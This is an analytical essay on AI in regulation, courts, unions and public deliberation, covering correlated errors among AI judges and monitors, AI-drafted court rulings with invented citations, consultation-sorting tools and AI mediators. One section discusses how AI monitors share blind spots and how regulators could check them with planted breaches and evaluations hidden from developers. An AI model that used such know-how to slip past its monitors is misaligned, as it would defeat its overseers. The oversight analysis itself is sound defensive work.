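LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* acknowledges that nobody knows when automated compliance will arrive or how fast costs will fall. It also notes that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. Automation should reduce honest mistakes and late filings, but it does much less to prevent deliberate concealment, since a company that wants to mislead a regulator can use AI to produce a complete and convincing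 report. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that computational methods will be the only feasible way for AI systems to comply, because manual methods can't keep up with the systems' size and speed of change. That may be true of routine records, but regulators still need a way to check whether the records are accurate.

### Can one AI system judge another?

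A regulator that uses AI to inspect AI has to worry that the two will make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this with ten AI judges. The average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth, with average correlation ρ, is:

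effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the significance calculation ignored the shared errors.

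The same arithmetic applies when an AI company and its regulator each run a monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of breaches. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1%, or 10 breaches in 1,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, both would miss about 2.9%, or 29 in 1,000. The second monitor is still well worth having, but it gives much less protection than the regulator might expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

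As models improve, they may share more errors, which would make them worse at catching one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. It warns that people may rely more on AI oversight as mistakes become harder to spot, while models become more likely to make the same ones.

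A regulator should therefore avoid judging a company's model with another model from the same company. Switching to a different kind of AI may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The two kinds went wrong in largely the same places, and the data could not show whether the cause was shared training, unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

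This work measures errors in answering questions or grading, and a monitor that searches an agent's records for signs of deception may fail in other ways. Human inspectors also share blind spots with one another, especially if they trained at the same agency with the same manual. AI monitors should be compared with what a regulator could do without AI, which may be to read almost none of a large set of agent logs.

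### Checks that don't share the monitor's errors

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A regulator could plant known breaches among a company's records and count how many its monitor finds. The AI Office's tender asks contractors for evaluation tools that only the Commission can see, which should make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test.

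Inspectors also need to read some of the records that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the monitor reads 100,000 agent logs and flags 500. Inspectors choose 300 of the others at random and find nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, they can then be 95% confident that fewer than 3/300, or 1%, of the unflagged logs contain a breach. There could still be nearly 1,000 breaches among those 99,500 logs. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing would lower the limit to about 100. Random checks can therefore catch a monitor that fails often, but they are unlikely to find a rare and catastrophic breach.

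Outside experts offer another check, provided the company doesn't control them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the current reliance on safety tests run by companies themselves or by assessors they choose. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI still chose the organisations.

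The terms also limit what they can publish. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

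Employees can tell a regulator things no monitor would find in a company's files, such as a manager's order to switch off a safeguard. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people who work with model developers, in any EU language, and can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. The public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

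## Can AI help courts and unions handle cases and bargaining faster?

Regulators can go looking for breaches, but courts have to wait for someone to sue, and unions often wait for a member to complain or for the next contract negotiation. If an insurer starts using AI to refuse valid claims, a court can't rule on it until a policyholder sues, and the claims handlers' union may not get to bargain over the system until its contract expires. AI tools could shorten some of the work of handling cases and bargaining. Researchers have measured the effect in courts, but most of what is known about unions' tools comes from announcements.

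### What courts use AI for

Courts use AI to transcribe hearings, sort cases, search for relevant law and draft orders or rulings. Mistakes become more serious in roughly that order. A clerk can check a transcript against the recording, and sorting a case wrongly mostly causes delay, but a false statement of law in a ruling can decide who wins.

Brazil has adopted these tools widely because its courts are overwhelmed. Its state courts ended 2025 with nearly 58 million cases pending, according to *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026). *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026) reports that over 16 years the number of new cases grew by 61% and the number of judges by only 18%. That means each judge receives about 37% more new cases than before.

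The CNJ, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts (*Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, 2025). Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) warns that courts have developed many of these tools without coordination, which makes it hard for outside groups to supervise them. The Supreme Court has kept its own drafting tool, MarIA, fairly narrow. According to Itabira Online, the tool can suggest responses to new petitions in only one type of case.

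Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* repeats a much bigger claim, that AI tools have increased case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%. We can't tell whether this figure means much without knowing which courts and kinds of case it covers.

### Faster clerks in Fortaleza

One of the few real measurements comes from the Brazilian city of Fortaleza. After a judge issues a ruling, a clerk prepares the document that carries it out, such as a summons or an order to seize assets. The state court built a tool called MIDAS that groups rulings with similar wording, so a clerk who receives ten nearly identical summons orders can analyse them once and prepare the ten documents together.

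Pierri and colleagues compared 37 clerks who used MIDAS, some of them only part of the time, with 25 who did not, over about six weeks in 2025. The MIDAS group prepared about 10 more documents per clerk per day, a gain of 37%. The average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12.

The researchers randomly assigned rulings, but not clerks, to the two groups, so one group may have started with faster workers. The comparison group also handled most of the urgent rulings, though adjusting for this barely changed the result. The study did not measure the quality of the documents. This gap matters less than it would for rulings, because a bad grouping wastes a clerk's time but doesn't change the judge's decision.

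Although the clerks with MIDAS got more done, their documents took longer to appear. The median document came out about six days after the ruling, compared with one day in the other group. Excluding urgent rulings, the medians were six days and two days. Waiting for similar rulings to accumulate may explain part of the difference. A court can therefore process more documents per day while litigants wait longer, at least until the backlog shrinks.

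The 37% gain happens to match the increase in new cases per judge, but it applies only to clerks. If judges are the bottleneck, faster clerks will only send cases back to them sooner. The court plans a larger, statewide trial, which will include a tool to help judges draft decisions and should show whether cases end earlier.

### Checking paperwork

When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor without a trial. The court is supposed to check the creditor's paperwork first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles. Of these, 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have ruled for the creditor. Another 10% awarded too much money, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before the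 court ruled.

Researchers worked with court attorneys and judges to build an assistant that helps reviewers check paperwork and cites its sources. In a test with 66 law students, it helped most with legal requirements that involved searching through many documents, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so a busy court might gain more.

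In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students typical legal tasks, some with AI and some without. Both AI tools, a general-purpose model and one that searched a legal database, made the students considerably faster on most tasks. Work done with the general-purpose model contained more invented sources than work done without AI, while work done with the database tool contained about as many. Citations make answers quicker to check, because a reviewer can open the cited page and see whether it supports the answer.

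There is less evidence about judges themselves. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on software that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend or miss a court date. It concludes that these tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to the advice. The tools are mostly older systems, so this is little evidence about tools that write whole drafts.

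### Rulings that cite cases that don't exist

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew or replaced orders that contained errors from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley published their explanations that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an order with quotations that didn't appear in the cases it cited, and he wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order naming people who weren't parties to the lawsuit, and he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

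A court can issue an order that relies on nonexistent cases even if none of its staff has used AI. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out such an order in a divorce case. A lawyer for one side had apparently written it, as often happens in busy courts, and the trial judge had signed it.

The fullest judgment on how much a decision-maker may leave to AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The operator of an adult care home claimed about C$1.2 million for 23 months in which the health service had not paid it. A private arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the operator had missed the contract's deadline, but his award cited legal scholarship and cases that did not exist. The court annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for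 Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning, and reports that every legal citation was invented.

Justice Martin Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator must write his own decision. The parties had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten, so they were entitled to his own judgement. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, and the public must be able to trust the process. The most interesting reason is that people who decide cases often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing, so an arbitrator who leaves the writing to someone else may never notice the mistake. Sheehan still allowed research assistants, translation and help with citations, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the text.

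The arbitrator's result may have been legally sound. Sheehan rejected the operator's other argument, that the contract's deadline was unlawful, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar deadline. But the award was still annulled more than eight months after it was issued. The arbitrator had issued it 32 days after the hearing, well within the 90 days the contract allowed. Even if AI had saved the arbitrator two weeks of writing, the parties would have lost far more time to the annulment.

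In this case, the invented citations revealed the problem. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such errors. As models invent fewer sources, rulings will contain fewer of them, but courts will also lose their clearest evidence that a decision-maker didn't do the work.

### An arbitrator with an AI first draft

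The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, now offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the parties upload their arguments and evidence, and the AI writes a summary that both sides can correct. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments and approves a structure for the legal analysis. The AI then writes the analysis and a proposed award, which the human revises if necessary and issues. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

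From its own early testing, the association expects the AI Arbitrator to finish cases 20 to 25% faster and at 35 to 45% lower cost than ordinary arbitration based on documents. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. A builder that owes money and wants to delay payment has little reason to agree once a dispute has started, though businesses can write the option into their contracts beforehand.

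A time saving of 20 to 25% is modest for a system that summarises the case, analyses the law and drafts the decision. The parties still have to prepare their arguments, read the summary and respond to it, and the arbitrator still has to check everything. An eight-month dispute would take about six months.

Because both parties agree to the process, it avoids one of the problems in Quebec, where the parties had expected the arbitrator to decide for himself. But Justice Sheehan's point about writing still applies. A human who starts with a finished analysis has less reason to work through the arguments independently and may miss something they would have noticed by doing so.

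### What a human judge still has to do

In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published guidelines for AI in courts. According to Odisha Plus' *UNESCO Global AI Guidelines for Judicial Systems* (2025), a judge must be able to understand how an AI tool reached a conclusion and explain it to the people in the case. If the judge can't, the court should not use the tool for substantive decisions. Courts should also disclose when and how they use AI. The Council of Europe has drafted guidelines that guarantee everyone access to a human judge and reserve judicial power for the courts.

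A strict reading of UNESCO's rule would exclude language models from anything that affects the result of a case, because not even their developers can fully explain how they reach a particular answer. A looser reading requires the judge to be able to explain why the answer is correct, using the law and the evidence. This is more practical, but the judge has to redo most of the reasoning, so AI can save time on searching and typing but not much on deciding.

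Courts' use of AI falls well short of the guidelines. A survey cited in OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* found that 44% of people working in justice systems used AI tools, but only 9% had received training. Brazil requires training, mainly for judges, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Its rules also let judges sign up for commercial chatbots if their court doesn't provide one, as long as they follow the national risk criteria. This gives judges in poorer courts access to the tools, but makes their use harder to check.

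### Would faster courts settle AI disputes sooner?

AI also makes it cheaper to sue. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. For about two decades, people without a lawyer accounted for roughly 11% of them, but by the 2025 fiscal year the share had reached 16.8%. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text, which flagged almost none from before ChatGPT and 18% of those from early 2026.

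If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed the same, this increase would raise the total number of cases by about 7%. Courts could probably absorb that, but the cases without lawyers have also become busier. By 2025 they produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, a response, an order or another step that may need a judge's attention. These cases are not ending any sooner, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

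AI may not be the main cause of the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. It also blames the Trump administration's retreat from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement, which left people to bring cases themselves. It adds that detection software has often been unreliable, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for their software did not include legal texts. Their own test partly answers this, because people almost certainly wrote the 800 older complaints without AI, and the software flagged only one of them. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

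A second study, *The New Pro Se*, covered about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same rise, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites the types of cases that have grown most, such as consumer credit, civil rights and foreclosure, as another sign of AI. But people short of money would bring or face the same types of cases, so this pattern fits both explanations. AI has probably contributed, but nobody knows how much.

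Filings by people with lawyers also grew, by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Georgetown response. Combined with the rise in cases without lawyers, this increases total filings by roughly 15%. A court that used to receive and close 1,000 cases a year would now receive 1,150. If AI helped it close 10% more, its backlog would still grow by 50 cases a year.

Some of the extra cases are useful. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a claim worth 600, and a lawyer would charge 2,000 to contest it. In the past, the policyholder would have given up. If AI helps her write the complaint herself, a court may learn of a practice that nobody would otherwise have challenged. Cheaper filing could matter as much as faster judging.

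The first lawsuit about a new use of AI will probably still take years. A policyholder suing an insurer, for example, needs the insurer's records, experts may have to examine the system, and the losing side can appeal. In 2020, drivers who worked through the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam for data about automated decisions that affected them. The appeal court ruled largely in their favour in April 2023. Faster legal research would have shortened the case only a little.

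AI could do much more to help courts apply a rule quickly than to help them decide on one. Once a top court has ruled that insurers may not refuse claims in a certain way, a tool like MIDAS could find thousands of pending cases that raise the same question, and clerks could prepare them together.

### When AI arrives in the middle of a contract

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would double nine times during a three-year union contract. The employer may not need to buy anything, because the company that supplies its scheduling software might add a feature that scores how fast each employee works and switch it on in a routine update.

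A union's options for challenging an employer's use of AI depend on the country and the contract. In Canada, if an employer introduces AI for a purpose the contract doesn't allow, such as discipline, the union may file a grievance, which is a formal complaint that the employer broke the contract. The employer then has to show that it introduced the technology reasonably and did not undermine the contract or the union's role, according to Canada Employment Human Rights Law's *AI in the Unionized Workplace* (2025). But a union usually files a grievance after the change, and by the time it gets a decision the employer may have reorganised the work around the system.

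Some countries give workers a say in workplace technology at any time. In Germany, an employer whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the council can also bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess AI systems. A 2021 Spanish law requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

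American unions have to win such rights one contract at a time. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes a contract at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, won rules that require studios to get an actor's consent for an AI replica and pay for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*.

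A right to consent is stronger than a duty to negotiate, because an actor can refuse. A duty to negotiate gives the union time and information, but neither side has to accept the other's proposal. LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers, reports that nurses at 17 hospitals won a say in AI rollouts in October 2024. Nurses were still protesting about hospital AI in July 2026. These reports show what unions have got into contracts, but they don't measure whether the clauses saved any jobs or pay.

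### Do union tools add bargaining power?

Unions have begun to use AI themselves, though they have published hardly any results. *AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026), by the executive vice president of the Utility Workers Union of America, gives the most detailed account. One of the union's branches, with nearly 8,000 members, has used AI to turn years of grievance files into searchable records of dates, contract articles, supervisors and settlements. The national union is adding AI to its contract database so that negotiators can search for, say, severance terms across many employers. Another branch is working on a chatbot that answers members' routine questions about their contract and sends harder ones to a union representative.

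Dillon gives no figures for the time saved and describes parts of the project in the future tense. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI* reports that the Service Employees International Union is also developing a contract chatbot, and that unions use AI to predict strikes and find workers who are ready to organise. LRI Online sells advice to employers and so has a reason to make unions sound formidable, so these claims need better evidence.

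Most of these tools save staff time without directly increasing bargaining power, because an employer loses nothing when a union representative finds a file sooner. Suppose a branch handles 600 grievances a year and its staff spend two hours on each looking for earlier cases. If AI cuts that to half an hour, the branch saves 900 hours a year, about half of a full-time job, which is valuable to a small union.

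Finding patterns across complaints could matter more than handling each one faster. For example, 40 workers in 12 depots might complain about shifts cancelled at short notice. Each complaint looks like one manager's mistake and ends in a small payment. But if the records show that the cancellations all began the week the company updated its scheduling software, the union can bring a single group grievance and demand a change to the software.

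Workers can do something similar without a union contract. In 2020 the delivery company Shipt changed how it paid its shoppers and did not publish the new formula. More than 200 shoppers sent screenshots of their pay to a tool, built by MIT researcher Dan Calacci, that extracted the figures. About 40% of them were earning less than before. But the company treated its shoppers as independent contractors, so they had no right to bargain over their pay.

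Better information also helps a union only to the extent that the employer lacks it. Employers already use AI to compare contracts across a sector and draft clauses, as Morgan Lewis' *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026) describes. A union's strength still depends on how much a strike would cost the employer, and that cost falls as AI takes over the members' work.

A right to early notice would probably speed up bargaining more than any of these tools. Suppose an insurer introduces an AI claims system in the fourth month of a three-year contract. If the union has no right to bargain during the contract, it has to wait 32 months to negotiate over the system. AI might cut its preparation for those talks from four weeks to one. A clause requiring 60 days' notice and negotiation would start the talks two months before the system arrives, 34 months earlier than otherwise.

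Courts can protect people whom no union covers, including policyholders and the roughly nine in ten American workers who aren't union members, but they usually act after the harm, while unions can sometimes act before it. Unions still need someone to enforce what they have won, usually an arbitrator in unionised American workplaces. Grievances often depend on what a manager said or whether a worker is telling the truth. The AAA considers its AI Arbitrator "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), so unions can't yet expect it to speed up many of their cases.

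## Can AI help the public deliberate and be heard at scale?

Most policyholders whose claims an insurer refuses will never sue it, and they have no seat at its bargaining table. They can reply to a public consultation, and a few might win a place in a citizens' assembly. But officials can need months to read a large consultation, and an assembly rarely has room for more than one or two hundred people. AI could help more people be heard in both by summarising their replies, mediating discussions between them, or representing people who are absent. But people may not form their own opinions if AI writes their replies instead of only summarising them.

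### Sorting 50,000 replies in two hours

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and go through every reply to mark which themes it contains. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult that proposes themes from all the replies. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each reply.

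In 2025 an independent commission used Consult while reviewing how England and Wales regulate water companies. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. That is under two seconds a reply, so they can't have read them all. In an earlier Scottish consultation, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each reply. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 3,400 replies in 22 hours, or 7% of the total, and would have needed about 320 hours to check them all.

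The job was also easier than the figure of 50,000 suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 replies, 96% of which came through four campaigns. All 970 replies from one campaign followed a single template. The commission dealt with two of the campaigns separately because their replies didn't follow its questions. Its own experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

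The commission published its summary 89 days after it stopped taking evidence on 23 April, and sorting took only two hours of that time.

### How accurate is the sorting?

Consult's testers use the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the themes it assigned were right) and recall (how many of the right themes it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds two themes in a reply and Consult finds only one of them, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67.

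On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of human reviewers, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. That supports the government's claim that the tool is about as reliable as a person. The government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of the groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, which had two chances to match while each group had one. If agreeing means choosing identical themes, Consult could match both groups only when they matched each other, which was on 55% of replies. On average, it therefore agreed with a single group at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%, of the time.

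*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.76 for the Scottish test, on a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of replies. In an earlier test, two human reviewers chose identical themes only 62% of the time. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The Incubator was also testing its own tool.

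### How sorting loses minority views

Reviewers in Scotland could mark a reply as "Other" if it gave a reason that was missing from the list of themes. They did so 793 times, and Consult 47 times. Consult was also 1.5 times as likely as reviewers to use the label "No Reason Given". In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's "No Reason Given" label because they judged that the person had given an unlisted reason. Some of the gap has other causes, since reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or for replies that were simply negative.

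An unusual view can also disappear earlier, when Consult shortens its first list of themes. The Scottish reviewers later felt that the longer list had covered most of the replies they had marked "Other".

Makinson and colleagues found that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they treat as the main thing policymakers need. That is reasonable for a consultation that works like a poll, but consultations often don't. Suppose 2,000 people reply to a consultation on refused insurance claims, and 12 deaf policyholders explain that they can appeal only by telephone. If Consult files their replies under "poor customer service" with 300 others, the ranking will be correct, but an official who relies on it will miss a problem she could have fixed with one sentence in the rule.

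Some checks would be quick. Consult labelled replies "No Reason Given" 1,086 times in Scotland, and at 23 seconds each an official could read them all in about seven hours. But the UK government said in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every reply. Officials would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted replies into them. The pressure to read less will grow if people use AI to send in more replies.

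A view can also be recorded accurately and still have no effect. The water commission asked people which outcome mattered most to them, and 361 of those who answered "other" explained why. Nationalisation was the most common theme in their explanations, at 19%. But the commission's remit covered only better regulation of the existing system, as the People's Commission on the Water Sector (2025), a critic of the review, complained, and a better tool for sorting responses would not have changed that.

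### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

Polis, an open-source tool that predates today's language models, maps disagreement instead of counting themes. People submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes most of the incentive to pick fights. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

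It does this by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small adjustment for statements that have few votes. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. Statement A has 90% support in the large group and 10% in the small one, or 74% overall. Statement B has 70% support in both groups. A simple vote would put A first, but Polis scores A at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so B ranks higher. A minority that forms its own group can therefore block a statement it dislikes, but 12 deaf policyholders scattered across both groups can't.

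The best-known case of Polis affecting a decision is from Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a volunteer-run project with government support, used it to discuss whether Uber's private drivers should be legal. Participants first split into one camp that favoured taxi drivers and another that favoured Uber. Over several weeks they wrote statements that both camps could support, for example on insurance and better service from ordinary taxis. Officials used these as the agenda for a public meeting with Uber and the taxi industry. In 2016 the government created a new type of taxi that passengers could book through an app.

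Polis didn't settle the Uber dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later, working with licensed car rental companies. Officials had no duty to act on vTaiwan's results, and the project later lost momentum. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to suggest and vote on ideas for the area's future. That is a large turnout for a local consultation, but the results feed into long-term planning, so it is hard to identify a decision they changed.

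### The Habermas Machine

People using Polis never have to write anything they could all sign. In a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that writes such a statement for them. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. A typical round took about 15 minutes, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

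1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank the statements. The system then holds a simulated election, under a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
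4. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The members rank these too, and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers chose one member from each of 75 six-person groups to mediate. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The AI wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

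Groups became less divided. The researchers scored agreement as the share of a group on the majority side of a question minus the share on the other side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to about one person in 25 switching to the majority side. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The researchers also found signs of a similar change when the human mediator's statement won, so a good shared statement may matter more than who writes it.

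The researchers also checked whether the machine favoured majorities. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29. Its weight rose to 0.36 in the statements written after the criticisms. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, the researchers recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for three one-hour online sessions. There was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one didn't hear from experts. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it. The outcome had no consequences, which probably made it easier to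 compromise.

### AI mediation since 2024

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 Google model, and the assembly took place in 2023. Today's models write far better and can read thousands of opinions at once, which makes their statements harder to check. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone would notice if a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody had expressed.

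They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could inspect each step. But the seating plan would matter a great deal. If 100 residents share a concern and one sits at each table, every table's statement might omit it, in which case it would never reach the clusters. If those residents fill ten tables instead, ten statements will be about it.

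Another risk is that the AI never writes the best statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether 16 sampled statements are enough when the number of possible statements is practically endless, and looks for a method that would guarantee minority groups some influence on the outcome.

Some results with other AI mediators are encouraging. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without agreement, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants' negative emotions eased after the AI's messages.

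People may give a view less weight because an AI passes it on. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior member. One version of an AI system rephrased the junior member's private objections and posted them, mixed with objections of its own, to hide who had raised them. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. A simpler version, which only posted its own counterarguments, left the juniors more satisfied because the group seemed more open to disagreement. This is awkward for unions and assemblies, because hiding who said something protects people with little power but can also make others stop listening.

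Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for the statement with the most support may therefore miss the point of deliberation, which is to have people answer one another's reasons. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement, for example that a group accepts a minimum wage rise but disputes its size. A parliament could use a statement like that. But the system still rewards approval, and vague statements are easy to approve of.

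### AI delegates

The AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues proposed would often have to predict what an absent person thinks. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) takes the idea furthest, proposing that every citizen have an AI agent, designed to reflect their opinions and values, that reads each proposed law and votes on it.

One sensible test of a delegate is whether the group reaches the same outcome with it as it would have reached with the person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines the task this way and shows that researchers can train language models to do it in discussions that aim at a shared statement. Other researchers have measured how often a model predicts someone's answer:

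- Gudiño and colleagues (2024) trained models on Brazilians' choices among 67 policy proposals in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted choices they had not seen with 69 to 76% accuracy, and did better for liberal and university-educated people.
- Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. It matched their survey answers about 69% of the time. The people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later about 81% of the time, so the model did 85% as well as they did.

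*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI delegates for company votes. It notes earlier findings that models can predict majority groups better than minorities and can caricature groups. Giving models more personal information seems to reduce the problem.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vote comes out right. Suppose that 52% of a million citizens support a rule requiring human review of refused claims, and that the AI delegates predicting their votes are right 75% of the time. If the delegates are equally accurate for both sides, they record 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 51% support, and the rule passes. If they are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, their overall accuracy is still about 75%, but they record 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 46% support, and the rule fails. Collecting more predicted votes wouldn't help, because the delegates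 would still undercount support. An election official would need to know the accuracy for each side, and she would have to ask people how they would vote to measure it.

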